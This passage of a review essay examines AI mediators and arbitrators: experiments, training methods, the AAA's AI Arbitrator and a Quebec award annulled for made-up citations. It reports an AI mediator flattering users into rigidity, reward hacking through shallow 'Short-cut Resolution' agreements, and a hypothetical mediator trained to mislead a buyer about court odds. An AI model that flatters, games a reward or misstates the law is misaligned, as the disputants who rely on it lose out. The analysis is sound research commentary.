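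The evidence on joint gains is weaker. Hale and Gratch tested whether the AI mediator's advantage over the human volunteers grew with the room for trades between the two sides. The result was marginal for the two sides' combined points (p = 0.056), significant for the seller's points alone (p = 0.04), and not significant for the buyer's (p = 0.16). Because a walk-away scores zero, these points reflect both how often people settled and how good their settlements were. The test also leaves out the disputes without a mediator, so it can't establish that the AI did better than no mediator.

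The AI proposed trades more often than the volunteers did, at 38% of its opportunities to speak against 7% of theirs, and its proposals were more specific. One volunteer told the two sides that they would both have to compromise. In one dispute, the AI offered a choice of two packages. In the first, the buyer would post a brief apology, and the seller would remove or update the review and give 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would pay to return the jersey for a full refund, and both would post neutral updates. The AI had introduced store credit and return postage as new things to trade, since neither was among the issues that the experiment gave the disputants.

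Hale and Gratch count this as a strength and suggest it may explain the joint gains. But Tan and colleagues' raters marked human writers down for proposing very specific solutions, reasoning that this may not be a mediator's job. The two studies' standards for good mediation partly conflict, so a model trained to please one set of judges could do badly with the other.

The main reason for caution about all these results is that the buyer was an AI. When two people argue over the jersey, about one dispute in five ends in impasse, but in this experiment more than half did, even without a mediator. Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer because many human buyers never get angry, and they wanted disputes that needed mediation. The experiment therefore shows how a mediator affects one person arguing with a machine. An angry human buyer might have reacted quite differently to the same messages.

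Both kinds of mediator could also see each side's priorities. That keeps the comparison fair, but it means the experiment mainly tests how well they used that information.

### Talking to each side alone

Mediators normally find out what people want by asking them, often in a private conversation before the two sides meet. But in Wissler and Hinshaw's survey of more than 1,000 mediators, 34% had no substantive conversation with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. Bergen and Kraus (2026) cite these figures in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* as a reason to automate mediation.

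Their system uses GPT-4o in four roles. One copy talks to the disputant. Another estimates what the disputant cares about and how they feel. A third checks each draft reply and can send it back if, for example, it asks two questions at once. The fourth writes a one-page report for the human mediator who will run the joint session.

To test the system, 38 students prepared for an imaginary quarrel with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes, and eighteen talked to human mediators. Bergen and Kraus call these mediators professional but don't describe their background. The two groups had similar results on the main measures. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.8 to 3.5 with the AI and from 3.1 to 3.7 with a human, and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by similar amounts. The AI was better at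 estimating the students' preferences, with a typical error of 0.61 points compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. However, the students had no reason to mislead a mediator who was helping them prepare, unlike a seller who can save money by exaggerating.

The AI was also a flatterer. Some 37% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, nearly twice the human mediators' 19%, and students often commented that it was "too positive". After talking to it, they rated the three issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 on average), while students who had talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). This is the wrong direction for a mediator, because someone who has dug in on every issue has less to trade. The checking model didn't catch the problem. It rejected only 2.6% of drafts, since no single compliment broke its rules and it was the accumulation that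 did the harm, if harm it was. (With so few students, the link between praise and stubbornness is only suggestive.)

Bergen and Kraus then changed the AI's instructions, telling it to affirm only where that would help the negotiation, to challenge vague answers, and to raise the possibility that a roommate saw things completely differently. They also made the checker stricter. With 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 17%. The rise in trust, from 3.0 to 3.4, was no longer statistically significant. Bergen and Kraus suspect that people used to flattering chatbots may find a less agreeable one jarring. They don't report whether these students became more flexible. No student in either study went on to negotiate with the roommates, who were fictional.

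Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports something similar in real cases. Attorneys complain that clients who consult AI come away with unrealistic expectations of their claims, which makes cases harder to settle. A party's own chatbot has no duty to be neutral, but an AI mediator that talks to each side in private could make both overconfident.

At least one commercial service builds its whole process around private conversations. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) describes Adri, an AI mediator for two-party disputes over less than $25,000, with a base price of $299. Adri questions each side separately, gives each a summary to correct, and shows each side the other's summary. It then immediately proposes a settlement, to avoid the usual manoeuvring over who makes the first offer. The parties vote on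 the proposal, tell Adri their reasons in confidence, and receive revised proposals, up to fifteen over seven days.

Each side can see how the other voted, but not why. Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* notes that mediators who make such proposals typically keep the votes hidden. Hiding them makes sense because if a buyer accepts a half refund and the seller refuses, a visible vote shows the seller that the buyer would settle for half, and the next round starts from there.

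### Quarrels online and at home

*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on quarrels with no refund to divide or agreement to sign. It used 737 hostile discussions from Reddit, on subjects from parenting to football. The models had to assess who was being unfair, what had set people off and where the quarrel escalated, and to write a message that would calm it down. A group of models, including some of the twelve being tested, drew up marking criteria for each discussion, people checked the criteria, and a small model gave marks out of ten. The averages ranged from 7.8 to 8.4, with the commercial models mostly ahead of the small open ones. Marks this close together, from an AI marker, don't tell us much about how people who are angry would respond.

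Li and colleagues used a small model to write the users' replies to the mediator. The simulated users became less abusive and used fewer exclamation marks, but they stayed about as argumentative. The researchers also compared the AI messages with ones that trained annotators had written as mediators for an earlier dataset. The AI messages were much longer and harder to read, and contained fewer questions. The length would matter in practice, because people in a heated online argument are unlikely to read a long message from a stranger.

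Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakSoftly*, decided against an AI mediator for couples because partners might treat a chatbot as a referee and compete for its verdict, or come to depend on it. Instead, their chat app holds back messages that contain an insult or a threat and suggests another wording to the sender. If asked, it also helps a user work out what both partners feel and need.

Eighteen couples tried three versions of an AI mediator in simulated and real conflicts. The most involved and sympathetic version worked best in the simulations, changing how people wrote and how they thought about the conflict. In real conflicts, a plainer, more neutral version worked better because it was less demanding for people who were already upset. This change in ranking is worrying because nearly everything known about AI mediators comes from simulated disputes.

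### Professionals and real cases

The mediation experiments measured how people rated messages, how emotional the next reply was, and how many points a deal was worth. None checked whether both sides later kept to a settlement. The stakes were also low. Sellers in Hale and Gratch's study could lose a $3 bonus, while the outcome of a custody case or a dismissal dispute may affect the next ten years of people's lives.

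Almost no studies compare AI with trained mediators. In *AI and Mediation*, slides for a UNCITRAL panel in March, McLaughlin (2026) stated that no study had compared AI with a trained, professional mediator on any task. Bergen and Kraus's study is a partial exception, but it covers ten minutes of preparation, not a mediation. *In a showdown of psychotherapists vs. ChatGPT, the latter wins* (Greenfield, 2025) reported a study of couples therapy in which ChatGPT did better than professionals. That result may not apply to mediation, where two opponents have to agree on terms.

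*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 professional mediators, averaging almost 14 years' experience, whose methods suggest what the volunteers lacked. Seventeen used open-ended questions to find out what lay behind a demand, and thirteen held private meetings during the mediation. One gave the example of a person who insists on turning the temperature down, but whose distress may go back to an uncle's death from pneumonia three years earlier. An AI mediator that moves quickly to a package of concessions would probably not learn of the death. Mediators in family and workplace disputes kept to a facilitative role, while those in business and small-claims cases were more directive, so GPT-5's tendency to propose terms would fit business and small-claims cases better. Sixteen of the 21 were interested in AI that could support them during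 a session without taking over.

Knowing that the mediator is an AI may change the result. McLaughlin cites research on empathy, including nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which AI-written replies made people feel heard, but much less so once they knew a machine had written them. The sellers in Hale and Gratch's study got their explanation only after the dispute was over. Bergen and Kraus's AI had instructions not to mention that it was an AI unless someone asked. A real service would presumably have to tell people at the start, and might then lose some of the calming effect.

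Trials on real cases could answer many of these questions, but they are hard to carry out. *Online Dispute Resolution of Low-Level Court Proceedings* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2023) describes two attempts at randomised trials of online dispute resolution in courts, both of which broke down, and concludes that the claimed benefits of these systems lack empirical proof. A larger trial, registered as *Using AI in Small-loan Mediation*, was designed to add an AI prediction to a random half of 5,000 mediations over unpaid loans, and to compare settlement rates, time spent and the debt collected. This design addresses the small size of Hale and Gratch's experiment, and measuring the debt collected tests whether settlements work in practice. But it only tests adding a prediction to a mediation, which is a much smaller job than running the conversation.

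Adri's founder, Renee Jackson, ran an informal comparison in a negotiation class, where seven groups of students used a human mediator and seven used an AI on the same facts. She told LawNext that many of the students preferred the AI. Early users of the service were less sure, and a large share wanted a human involved somewhere. Mediation Magazine reports that Dyspute.ai now sells Adri to mediation providers, whose staff can watch a case and step in. It also reports that Jackson hoped to have a meaningful amount of data from pilot cases by autumn 2026.

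Even good data on settlements would not measure everything mediators are trying to achieve. Many of the mediators who spoke to Garcia Ayala and colleagues judged success by whether people could talk to each other afterwards. One described workplace cases in which the two sides air their grievances, agree to disagree, and go back to work with nothing in writing. Both sides would have scored zero for that outcome in Hale and Gratch's experiment.

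## How a model can be trained to mediate

The AI mediators in the experiments above are mostly general-purpose models following written instructions. Developers can also train a model to mediate if they have examples of good mediation for it to copy or a way to score its attempts. The best-known system trained this way, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, deals with political disagreements rather than refund claims. It takes a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and writes a statement meant to win the endorsement of everyone in a small group. The statement can set out shared values or, as the follow-up essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests, record what the group agrees and disagrees on. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

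### From five opinions to one statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each member of the group, which usually has five, privately writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts a number of candidate group statements from these opinions.
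3. A reward model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements that the group will see.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements in the light of the critiques, and the members vote again.

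The members never talk to each other, so the machine works like a mediator who only holds private meetings and then makes a proposal. Its two models both started as Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that was already old in 2024. The team trained one copy to draft statements and the other to predict rankings, using data from 2,110 people in the UK who went through the procedure.

The drafting model often produces several versions of the same idea, which can split the vote. Suppose three of the five members prefer statement A and two prefer B. If the model also drafts two near-copies of A and everyone votes for a single favourite, A's three supporters may each choose a different version, letting B win with two votes. The Schulze method, a voting rule, avoids this by comparing the statements in pairs, so that every version of A beats B by three to two.

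A vote can still pass over a good compromise. Suppose five members rate statements from one to seven. Three would give A a 6 and two would give it a 2, while all five would give C a 5. A wins the vote, although C has the higher average and nobody dislikes it. An earlier version of the machine used predicted ratings instead, and could maximise either the average rating or the rating of the least satisfied member. Both methods would have picked C. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that ratings give people a reason to exaggerate, because someone who claims to detest A gains influence over the result.

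### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These volunteers received some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the volunteer's 44%, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine also wrote longer statements, which people tended to like, but its lead in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative, though not reliably fairer as summaries or better at including the minority's view.

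The critiques helped. Members preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 50 groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points, and a unanimous one scores 100. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not change. However, an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human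 mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the procedure may have caused the convergence, rather than the AI.

A group can converge because the minority gives in. The majority grew in about 30% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%, so opinion did drift towards the larger side. The statements were more even-handed. Tessler and colleagues used a numerical representation of the texts to estimate how much weight each side had in each statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and they had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in those written after the critiques.

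The team repeated the procedure in three weekly online sessions with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and division fell again. On some questions, opinions also moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused such shifts. Shifts this large are still a reason to care who runs such a machine and chooses its questions.

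The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and found that the predicted vote mattered most for endorsement. This may be the most useful finding for anyone hoping to train a mediator. Their small trained model also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model working from instructions alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result might be different today.

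### Criticisms and successors

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several published criticisms. Volpe argues that maximising consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a disagreement. That is possible, but the machine's training rewards endorsement, so it will spell out a disagreement only if people endorse statements that do. Palomo Hernández objects that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. The example of statements A and C supports this objection, since the voting rule alone determines whether a divisive statement beats a compromise.

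Others object to what the procedure leaves out. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. The follow-up essay concedes that people who never meet may not build the trust they need to carry out what they agreed. It also warns that with very large groups, a machine rewarded for endorsement might produce short, bland statements that nobody could object to. To avoid this, it suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables' statements ten at a time. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that the procedure still requires people to read, write and come back, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf.

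Disputes also differ from political statements in that settling one can require a person to give something up, while endorsing a statement about the voting age does not. A jersey seller who agrees to a refund has to pay it, however well the mediator has worded the agreement. So predicted endorsement may be a poor guide to whether two people will settle.

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, trained an AI facilitator for groups of three, who discussed a policy, agreed on a charity to support, and divided real money under rules that gave them unequal bargaining power. The training produced a rulebook for the facilitator and left its underlying model unchanged. The researchers first recorded 432 conversations in which the facilitator followed instructions written by experts. One model drew lessons from these recordings and from what the participants said afterwards,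 and another turned the lessons into rules. The facilitator then replied to the same moment in a recorded conversation twice, once with the old rulebook and once with the new, and an AI judge picked the better reply without knowing which rulebook had been used. The system dropped rules that kept producing worse replies.

The final rulebook has 53 rules for the facilitator, such as keeping quiet during rapid exchanges and putting one question to one person at a time. On recordings that the system had not learned from, the AI judge preferred this facilitator's choices to those of the expert-instructed one 61% of the time. Liu and colleagues then tried the facilitator with 154 new groups. It spoke 25% less, and participants reported less friction (1.42 on a five-point scale, down from 1.60). But groups did not agree more often. With the learned rules, 84% chose a charity unanimously and 77%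 validly divided the money, compared with 88% and 85% with the expert instructions. Both differences could be chance, and the two sets of groups took part in separate studies. Liu and colleagues see a weakness in scoring one reply at a time, because staying silent may be the best choice at each moment and still leave a group without help it needed.

### Simulated disputes

Liu and colleagues paid 894 people to hold conversations that researchers could read. Real mediations are usually confidential so that people can speak freely, which means developers usually can't get transcripts to train a model on. Researchers have therefore turned to using language models to simulate disputants.

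Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, built a simulator called AgentMediation from 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. The records give the facts and the resolution but leave out the conversation. In the simulation, the parties state their claims, the mediator receives the facts and proposes a solution, and they bargain for up to five rounds. Chen and colleagues ran the simulation more than 14,000 times, varying the causes of the disputes, the mediator's access to legal sources, and the parties' style of handling conflict. The table shows the results when all the parties to a dispute had the same style. Satisfaction and the risk of a lawsuit are on scales from 0 to 100.

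| Style of all parties | Settled | Satisfaction | Risk of a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborating | 99% | 61 | 19 |
| Compromising | 99% | 59 | 19 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53 | 17 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 45 | 26 |
| Competing | 11% | 35 | 64 |

Accommodating parties, who put the other side's interests first, nearly always settled but were less satisfied than collaborating ones. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus and treat its match with social theory as evidence in the simulator's favour. That evidence is weak, because language models are trained on a great deal of social theory and the researchers had assigned each party its style.

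Chen and colleagues' comparison with human work is more informative. Legal experts compared simulated mediations of 20 disputes with versions written by people, on 18 points such as whether the mediator kept order, and mostly rated the two as equal. But other legal experts had reconstructed the human versions, because nobody had a transcript of what the parties really said. The simulated mediators were also weak on law. The model used for most of the simulations found only 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for the cases, and only 36% with a legal search tool.

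Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, got closer to real conversations by scanning detailed case accounts from 15 Chinese books on mediation. The accounts are untidy, so a chain of language models standardises the text, adds relevant laws, lists the facts that must not change, and rewrites each case as a dialogue. This produced 972 dialogues about matters such as quarrels between neighbours, unpaid wages and divorce. Each of the mediator's turns is labelled with one of eleven strategies, and each party's turn is labelled with one of four stages in that party's attitude. The facts come from real cases, but a model wrote at least some of the words. Writers on mediation also presumably prefer to publish cases that went well.

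Success in a simulation depends heavily on how difficult the disputes are. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, had a model search the web for real conflicts and turn them into scenarios, and kept only the 40 that ended in impasse three times running without a mediator. They tested eight models as mediators and measured how much of the remaining disagreement each one closed:

Consensus gain = (S_med − S_unmed) / (1 − S_unmed) × 100

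S_med is the final level of agreement with a mediator, from 0 to 1, and S_unmed is the level without one. If agreement would have reached 0.4 without a mediator and reaches 0.6 with one, the gain is 33. The best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged a gain of 34. In AgentMediation's standard setting, by contrast, 82% of disputes settled. Yun and colleagues also found that the average gain ranged from 41 in buying and selling disputes to 17 in disputes within organisations. Results from disputes like the one over the jersey may therefore overstate how well AI mediators would do elsewhere. The commercial models tested were small and cheap, and a stronger model might do better.

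### Whether simulated disputants behave like people

Models' behavior in the jersey quarrel can be compared directly with people's, because thousands of people have acted it out. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) had four models play both sides 250 times each, with personalities and priorities matched to those of human participants, and compared the results with 248 human conversations. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away from 53% of its disputes, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from almost none, and people from about one in five. All the models expressed more anger than people did. By an automatic measure, GPT-4.1 expressed about 1.6 times as much, and Claude more than twice as much. The models' anger also varied less from one conversation to the next. Claude came closest to people in how it mixed threats, appeals to rules and offers,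 and GPT-4.1 came closest in most other respects.

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) examined which disputants got better deals. Among people, a disputant's personality had no detectable effect on the final score. In all three models tested, more agreeable disputants got worse deals. The models also differed in which role did better. After adjusting for personality, the study's estimates imply that human buyers finished about 6 points ahead of sellers. With GPT-4o mini playing both parts, sellers finished about 34 points ahead, and with Claude, buyers finished about 24 points ahead.

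Differences like these matter more for training than for testing, because a mediator adapts to the disputants it practises with. If it practises with GPT-4o mini, it may learn to shield buyers from an advantage that real sellers don't have. If it practises with disputants who hardly ever walk away, like those played by Claude, it can press them very hard with little risk of losing a settlement. Newer models may imitate people better, but a developer would have to check this for each new model and kind of dispute.

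### Training by reinforcement

Wei and colleagues used their dialogues to train a mediator called ProMediAgent. A small model chooses one of the eleven strategies, such as asking someone to see the other side's point of view, and a larger model writes the message. The small model first learned to choose the strategy recorded at each point in the dialogues. It then trained in 1,000 simulated mediations. During each one, another language model judged whether the situation had worsened, stayed the same, improved or reached an explicit resolution. The system repeated each judgement several times and used the average as the reward.

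| ProMediAgent's training | Cases resolved | Average turns | Change in parties' attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 12.6 | 0.80 |
| Copying the recorded strategies | 77% | 11.6 | 0.97 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 91% | 10.3 | 0.99 |

The last column shows how far parties moved, on average, along the four stages of attitude from start to end. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 14 percentage points but barely changed this figure. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model that received advice from another AI shifted attitudes more (1.09) but resolved only 77% of cases.

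Part of the explanation is reward hacking. Wei and colleagues describe "Short-cut Resolution", in which mediators reach a superficial agreement without dealing with everyone's claims because the reward model classifies it as a resolution. The same reward model is used to determine which test cases were resolved, so the 91% may include some of these shortcuts. The simulated parties were also fairly easy to satisfy, since a version of the mediator that chose its strategies at random still resolved 68% of cases.

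*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which trains bargainers rather than mediators, lists three further difficulties that don't arise when a model practises arithmetic: the text grows with every round, the other side's behaviour changes during training, and the reward has to cover both the quality of the deal and correct procedure. Because negotiations differ from one another, it compares several attempts at the same one. Training a mediator would require something similar, or the model might get credit for tactics it happened to use in an easy dispute.

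### What to reward

A reward for settlement is the simplest to measure, but it can train a mediator to bully. Suppose the jersey cost $100. If the dispute goes to court, each side will spend $30, and the buyer has an even chance of winning a full refund. On average, the buyer would end up with $20 and the seller would lose $80, so any refund between those amounts leaves both better off. The buyer has no lawyer and needs money this week, while the seller can wait.

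Say the mediator has three tactics. It can propose $50. It can press the buyer to take $10 by saying a court would almost certainly side with the seller. Or it can press the seller to pay $90. The chances of settlement below are invented, but reflect which side can more easily refuse.

| Tactic | Chance of settlement | Expected joint gain | Expected gain of the worse-off side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose $50 | 54% | $32.40 | $16.20 |
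| Press the buyer to take $10 | 76% | $45.60 | −$7.60 |
| Press the seller to pay $90 | 20% | $12.00 | −$2.00 |

Each settlement earns one point. If the model starts by using the three tactics equally often, its average reward is 0.50. Pressing the buyer earns 0.76, so training makes this tactic more common. The fair proposal of $50 earns 0.54, slightly above the starting average, so it also becomes more common at first. But as the model presses buyers more often, its average reward rises above 0.54, and training then makes the fair proposal less common too. The model ends up telling buyers that they would lose in court, and each buyer who believes it ends up $10 worse off than in court. The reward depends only on whether the parties settle, so if sellers were the ones who couldn't wait, the same training would produce a mediator that pressed sellers.

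Rewarding joint gains doesn't help here. Every settlement saves the two sides $60 in court costs, whatever the refund, so this reward ranks the tactics exactly as a reward for settling does. Rewarding joint gains is useful when the two sides have several issues to trade, because some settlements then create more value than others. The trainer must then know how much each side cares about each issue. Hale and Gratch tied each participant's bonus to the priorities that participant had stated, but real disputants have reasons to misstate theirs.

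In the table, $50 is the best proposal only when judged by the gain of the worse-off side. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a mediator for software agents on fairness measures, including the return of the agent that does worst. That mediator can read the agents' returns directly. A mediator for people would have to estimate them from what people say, and each side would benefit from appearing worse off. This measure also leaves out rights, so $50 is the best proposal even when the seller owes the full $100.

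It is easy to ask parties how satisfied they are, but a buyer who believes a false prediction about the court may be quite satisfied with $10. Training a mediator to maximize satisfaction would also reward flattery, which Bergen and Kraus's mediator produced without any such training. Satisfaction is hard even for experts to judge. When Chen and colleagues asked three experts to rate parties' satisfaction in simulated mediations, the experts' ratings agreed only weakly with each other, and about as weakly with the AI's.

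Measuring durability, meaning whether both sides keep to the settlement, would expose many of these problems, because people who feel cheated are more likely to stop complying or go to court. But the results take months, which is far too slow for a training method that needs thousands of attempts. Chen and colleagues' simulator instead has an AI estimate the risk of a lawsuit. The AI's estimates agreed fairly well with those of legal experts, but the experts were guessing too, since simulated parties never go to court.

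All these rewards score results, but the mediator in the example went wrong by misleading the buyer about the law. A developer could penalise such statements directly, though lawyers would have to check a large sample of messages. Liu and colleagues' rulebook is a partial alternative. Reinforcement learning stores a tactic like pressing the buyer in the model's internal numbers, where it is hard to find. If the rulebook contained a rule to press whichever side gives way more easily, a person could read and delete it before the mediator was used.

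## AI that decides the case

An arbitrator's bad decision binds the loser, unlike a mediator's bad proposal. Arbitration bodies have still begun to give AI part of the arbitrator's job, though so far a person signs the decision.

### A case before the AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit, launched its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. At launch, the service covered only two-party construction disputes in which the arbitrator decides from documents, without a hearing (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitration institution had used AI to generate awards before.

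Imagine that a plasterer says a builder owes $30,000 for finished work, and the builder answers that a third of the walls have cracked. Under the Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), their case would go like this:

1. The plasterer files a short account of the dispute online and pays $2,500, which includes the human arbitrator's fee.
2. The builder has ten business days to agree to the procedure. If the builder refuses, the plasterer gets the money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for it.
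3. The two sides take turns to upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each turn.
4. The AI summarises what each side has submitted, and both sides check the summaries and comment on them.
5. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the Association's list. Either side can have that person replaced by objecting on grounds such as bias.
6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, and signs.

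The award is due five business days after the comment period ends. The parties can agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

According to the Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the plasterer and the builder never see the draft award or the analysis of the main issues that the AI prepares for the arbitrator. They can therefore correct the AI if it overlooks an invoice, but not if it draws the wrong conclusion from one. After the arbitrator signs the award, the rules allow corrections only of clerical, typing and arithmetic errors.

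Much therefore depends on how carefully the arbitrator reads the draft. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations when reviewing them, even if they are wrong. An arbitrator who has a finished draft, a few days to review it and is paid part of a $2,500 fee has little reason to start again from the documents. A good test of this safeguard would be how often arbitrators change which side wins.

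### Training data and claimed savings

The Association trained the system on its own past construction awards, then refined it with examples labelled by experts. Mayer Brown puts the number of awards at more than 1,500, while Law360 (2025) gives about 1,400, all from cases decided on documents. These awards suit the task, but they record only what arbitrators decided. Courts don't review whether arbitrators got the merits right, so nobody has checked the training examples for correctness. Gorer points out that the AI may favour certain contract clauses or industry practices if past arbitrators did.

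The Association says that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less, and describes these figures as early results. In December 2025, Law360 reported much the same figures as expected savings. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued an award by March 2026, so the savings are best read as the Association's own projections.

Another of its projections, reported in Akin's *International Arbitration*, is an award in 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75. This would cut the time by 40–50%, about twice the saving the Association now advertises. It also depends on both sides moving faster than the rules require, because the deadlines add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, before counting the time for comments on the summaries. The rules allow a builder who would rather pay later to use all of that time.

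Quinn Emanuel attributes the lack of awards partly to the need for both sides to consent. Consent is hard to get once a dispute has begun, because whoever owes the money rarely wants a quicker decision. The American Arbitration Association has tried to widen the tool's use during 2026 by extending it to commercial cases. In March it also introduced the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision based on that party's own submissions (American Arbitration Association, 2026). Its weakness is that it leaves out the other side's evidence. A plasterer who tries it before filing won't have seen the builder's photographs of the cracks, so the simulated decision can't take them into account.

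### An award built on invented authorities

In a Canadian case, an arbitrator used AI without telling the parties. Osman, a care centre in Montreal, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health authority for a period when it wasn't paid. Their agreement allowed 90 days for a written notice of disagreement. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the notice didn't arrive until August 2024. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

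The award's analysis cited six authorities. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, five of them (three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award) did not exist, and the sixth, a labour tribunal decision, did not support the point it was cited for. Osman and its trade association asked a court to annul the award.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the parties challenging an arbitrator's award first argued that the 90-day limit on claims illegally shortened the three years that Quebec law allows. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court rejected this argument on 22 April because a court may not re-examine the merits of an award, even one that looks "surprising, or even legally tenuous". He also thought the limit was valid, so the arbitrator had reached a defensible conclusion on the main legal question.

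Sheehan annulled the award anyway, because Quebec's procedural code allows this when an arbitrator has not followed the arbitration procedure. Parties to an arbitration choose a particular person for that person's expertise and judgement, and they are entitled to that person's own decision and reasons. Having to write reasons makes a decision-maker consider the issues and guards against arbitrary rulings. Arbitrators also deliberate in secret so that the award reflects their own opinion. Sheehan concluded that an arbitrator who lets someone or something else take over the reasoning and writing has delegated a job that only the arbitrator may do. Because the award's reasoning depended on authorities that were all either invented or irrelevant, he inferred that the arbitrator had handed the reasoning over to AI and had not checked the output. The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

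Under the judgment, arbitrators may use AI if they remain responsible for the reasoning, just as they may use researchers, translators and clerks, or try out ideas on colleagues. An invented citation does not automatically undo an award, because the court must consider whether the fault could have affected the outcome. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* argues that it could have in this case, because an arbitrator who had checked the sources might have decided differently. That is possible, but the judge himself thought the time limit valid, which weakens the argument.

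The ruling is also hard to enforce against a careful arbitrator. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without obvious signs such as invented citations. An arbitrator who has AI write the whole award and then spends ten minutes checking that the cases exist has delegated just as much of the reasoning as one who skips the check, but leaves no such sign.

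The American procedure avoids part of this problem because the plasterer and the builder agree beforehand that AI will draft the award, so neither can complain that they didn't choose the procedure. But they have also agreed that a human arbitrator will review the draft, and if the arbitrator signs it without thinking, Sheehan's objection applies again.

### What the law allows

California has gone further than the Quebec court. Its Senate Bill 574, signed on 30 September 2026, prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to the official summary reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Arbitrators must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record. Most California laws take effect the January after they pass, which would mean January 2027 for this one.

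The Association opposed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Before it passed, Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that the bill would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in the state. Whether it does will depend on whether drafting an award that a human can rewrite counts as part of deciding the case. The Association's public page says that only the human arbitrator decides. Under its rules, however, both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", and a lawyer challenging an award could quote that phrase.

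The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the AI system itself. It classes AI as high-risk if the system is meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution is also high-risk, but the Act's preamble limits this to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, as an arbitration award does. Software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, falls outside the high-risk category.

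High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must manage the risks, document the system, keep records of its operation and make sure that a person can oversee and override it. The preamble adds that AI may support judges but that humans must make the final decision. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. (The other new date, 2 August 2028, is for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.)

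### Models and human judges on the same cases

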